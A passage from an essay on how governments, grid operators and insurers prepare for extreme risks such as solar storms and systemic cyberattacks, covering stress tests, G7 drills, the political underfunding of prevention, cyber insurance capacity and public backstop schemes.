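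Forecasters can see a solar eruption leave the Sun many hours before it reaches Earth, but they learn the direction of its magnetic field, which largely determines the storm's strength, only when it passes spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) presents a machine-learning system that predicts where damage is likely 30 to 60 minutes before a storm arrives. An eruption moving at 2,000 kilometres a second would travel from those spacecraft to Earth in about 12 minutes, so any forecast that depends on them will give less warning in an extreme storm. Grid operators would have time to carry out a switching plan only if they had already written it.

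Stress tests examine what happens when an event exceeds the worst case planned for. After Fukushima, European regulators had every nuclear operator assume the loss of one defence after another, however unlikely, and report any "cliff edges", the points at which slightly worse conditions would lead to much worse consequences. The method doesn't require probabilities, so it suits hazards whose size nobody can estimate well.

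Financial authorities use drills. On 18 May 2026 the G7 countries simulated a large cyberattack on all their financial systems at once, according to Bank of Canada (2026). Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors took part, and the G7 has since adopted a plan to hold exercises more often. In a letter that FSB (2026) published in August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned G20 ministers about the effect of the most advanced AI models on cyber risk. He called for strong recovery plans and more resilient outside suppliers.

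The G7's next step is less certain. In October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the group would hold joint exercises on AI-driven attacks (Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*). The official communiqué, quoted in Radiocor's *G7*, mentioned only a discussion of AI's effect on cyber risk and of ways to strengthen preparedness. InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) reports that the G7 had published no dates or scenarios, and that private banks might join.

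Private firms' participation matters because they run most of the payment systems that an attack would hit. A drill among officials tests whether the right people can reach one another and agree on a statement, but not whether a bank can rebuild its systems from backups, a task that took the shipping company Maersk ten days in 2017.

### Why prevention gets too little money

Politicians have little to gain from spending on protection against a 100-year event. The chance that the event happens during a four-year term is about 4%, so in about 96 of every 100 terms voters see the cost but not the benefit.

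In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential election results with federal disaster spending, county by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

Voters may have reasons for this. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in 2019 that people cannot easily tell useful prevention from money that a politician is steering to friends, while the need for relief is obvious. If so, independent assessments of what a project would prevent might help more than public campaigns about disasters. The $15 figure comes from ordinary American disasters, many of which recur often enough for the savings to show up in the data, so it can't be used to estimate the return on preparing for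 a sudden break in cryptography.

Companies have a related problem because they pay for protection while other people suffer much of the damage. A New Zealand blackout would cost Transpower some revenue and repairs, but its customers would bear most of the lost output shown in the table above. TEPCO faced the same choice in 2008, when taking the simulation seriously could have meant expensive work with no visible return. This is the usual argument for a binding rule such as TPL-007, but such a rule works only if the regulator checks the numbers.

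### What insurers can carry

An insurance limit is also a chosen worst case. Japanese law required TEPCO to hold ¥120 billion in financial cover for the Fukushima Daiichi site. Since the accident, the company has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, mostly with money from a state-backed fund.

Cyber insurance leaves a similar gap. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurer-funded research body, compared annual premiums of $12 billion to $14 billion with guesses that cybercrime costs $1 trillion to $8 trillion a year. The guesses are too rough to measure the gap, but even the lowest is more than 70 times the premiums.

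Insurers can cover enormous hurricane losses because a storm in Florida does not cause an earthquake in Japan. A cyber event is not confined to one region. According to the study by Swiss Re and the London School of Economics that Hinton reports, three firms held 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024 and three companies process 97% of credit card transactions. One failure could bring claims from unrelated customers under several kinds of policy on the same day. This makes reinsurers reluctant to take on cyber risk, according to the Geneva Association.

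Swiss Re's claim that extreme cyber accumulation is too large for private companies can be roughly checked against the capital of the world's reinsurers, which the broker Aon put at about $715 billion at the end of 2024. The industry could survive the highest of the commercial models' 200-year losses, about $46 billion, or 6% of that capital. If insurers had to pay 10% to 20% of a $3.5 trillion loss, the share Parametrix expected them to pay for the CrowdStrike outage, they would owe $350 billion to $700 billion. That is between about half and nearly all of the capital, which also backs hurricane and earthquake cover.

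In practice insurers would pay less, because they limit what each policy covers. Since 2023 the Lloyd's market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. A repeat of NotPetya might therefore not bankrupt insurers, but many victims would have no cover.

More capital alone would not close the gap, since cyber reinsurance already had too much capital competing for business in 2026. Swiss Re Institute (2026) similarly sees insurability, ahead of the supply of capital, as the main constraint on large new infrastructure projects.

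One proposal is to pass more of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. At least five insurers and reinsurers have issued cyber securities of this general kind since the start of 2023, according to the Geneva Association. Geneva Association (2026) argues that the market needs standard policies, better risk models and easier trading to grow substantially. Issuers may also need to persuade investors who like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes do not depend on share prices. A very large cyberattack could cause a market crash, so these investors might lose money on their cyber bonds and their other investments at the same time.

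The other proposal is a public backstop. Swiss Re suggested a state-supported insurer of last resort some years ago, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber risk needs government as insurer of last resort*. Swiss Re Institute's *Cyber insurance* describes a scheme in which insurers and a government-backed fund split the systemic losses.

The US terrorism insurance programme has been a working model since 2002. Each insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the lines covered. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, until the total reaches $100 billion. An insurer with $10 billion in premiums and $12 billion in claims would pay the first $2 billion and a fifth of the remaining $10 billion, or $4 billion in all. The government would pay the other $8 billion and could recover some of it later through a charge on policies.

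Swiss Re has an interest in a government backstop, since it would let reinsurers sell more cover while taxpayers carried the most dangerous layer of risk. Cheap public cover could also weaken the incentive to keep good backups or avoid a risky supplier, unless the government charged a realistic price, which nobody can calculate from the historical record.

Governments often pay anyway. After the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the company's suppliers. If it had agreed a scheme beforehand, it could have asked for something in return, such as tested backups and a list of critical suppliers, but it had much less room to bargain once the factories had stopped.
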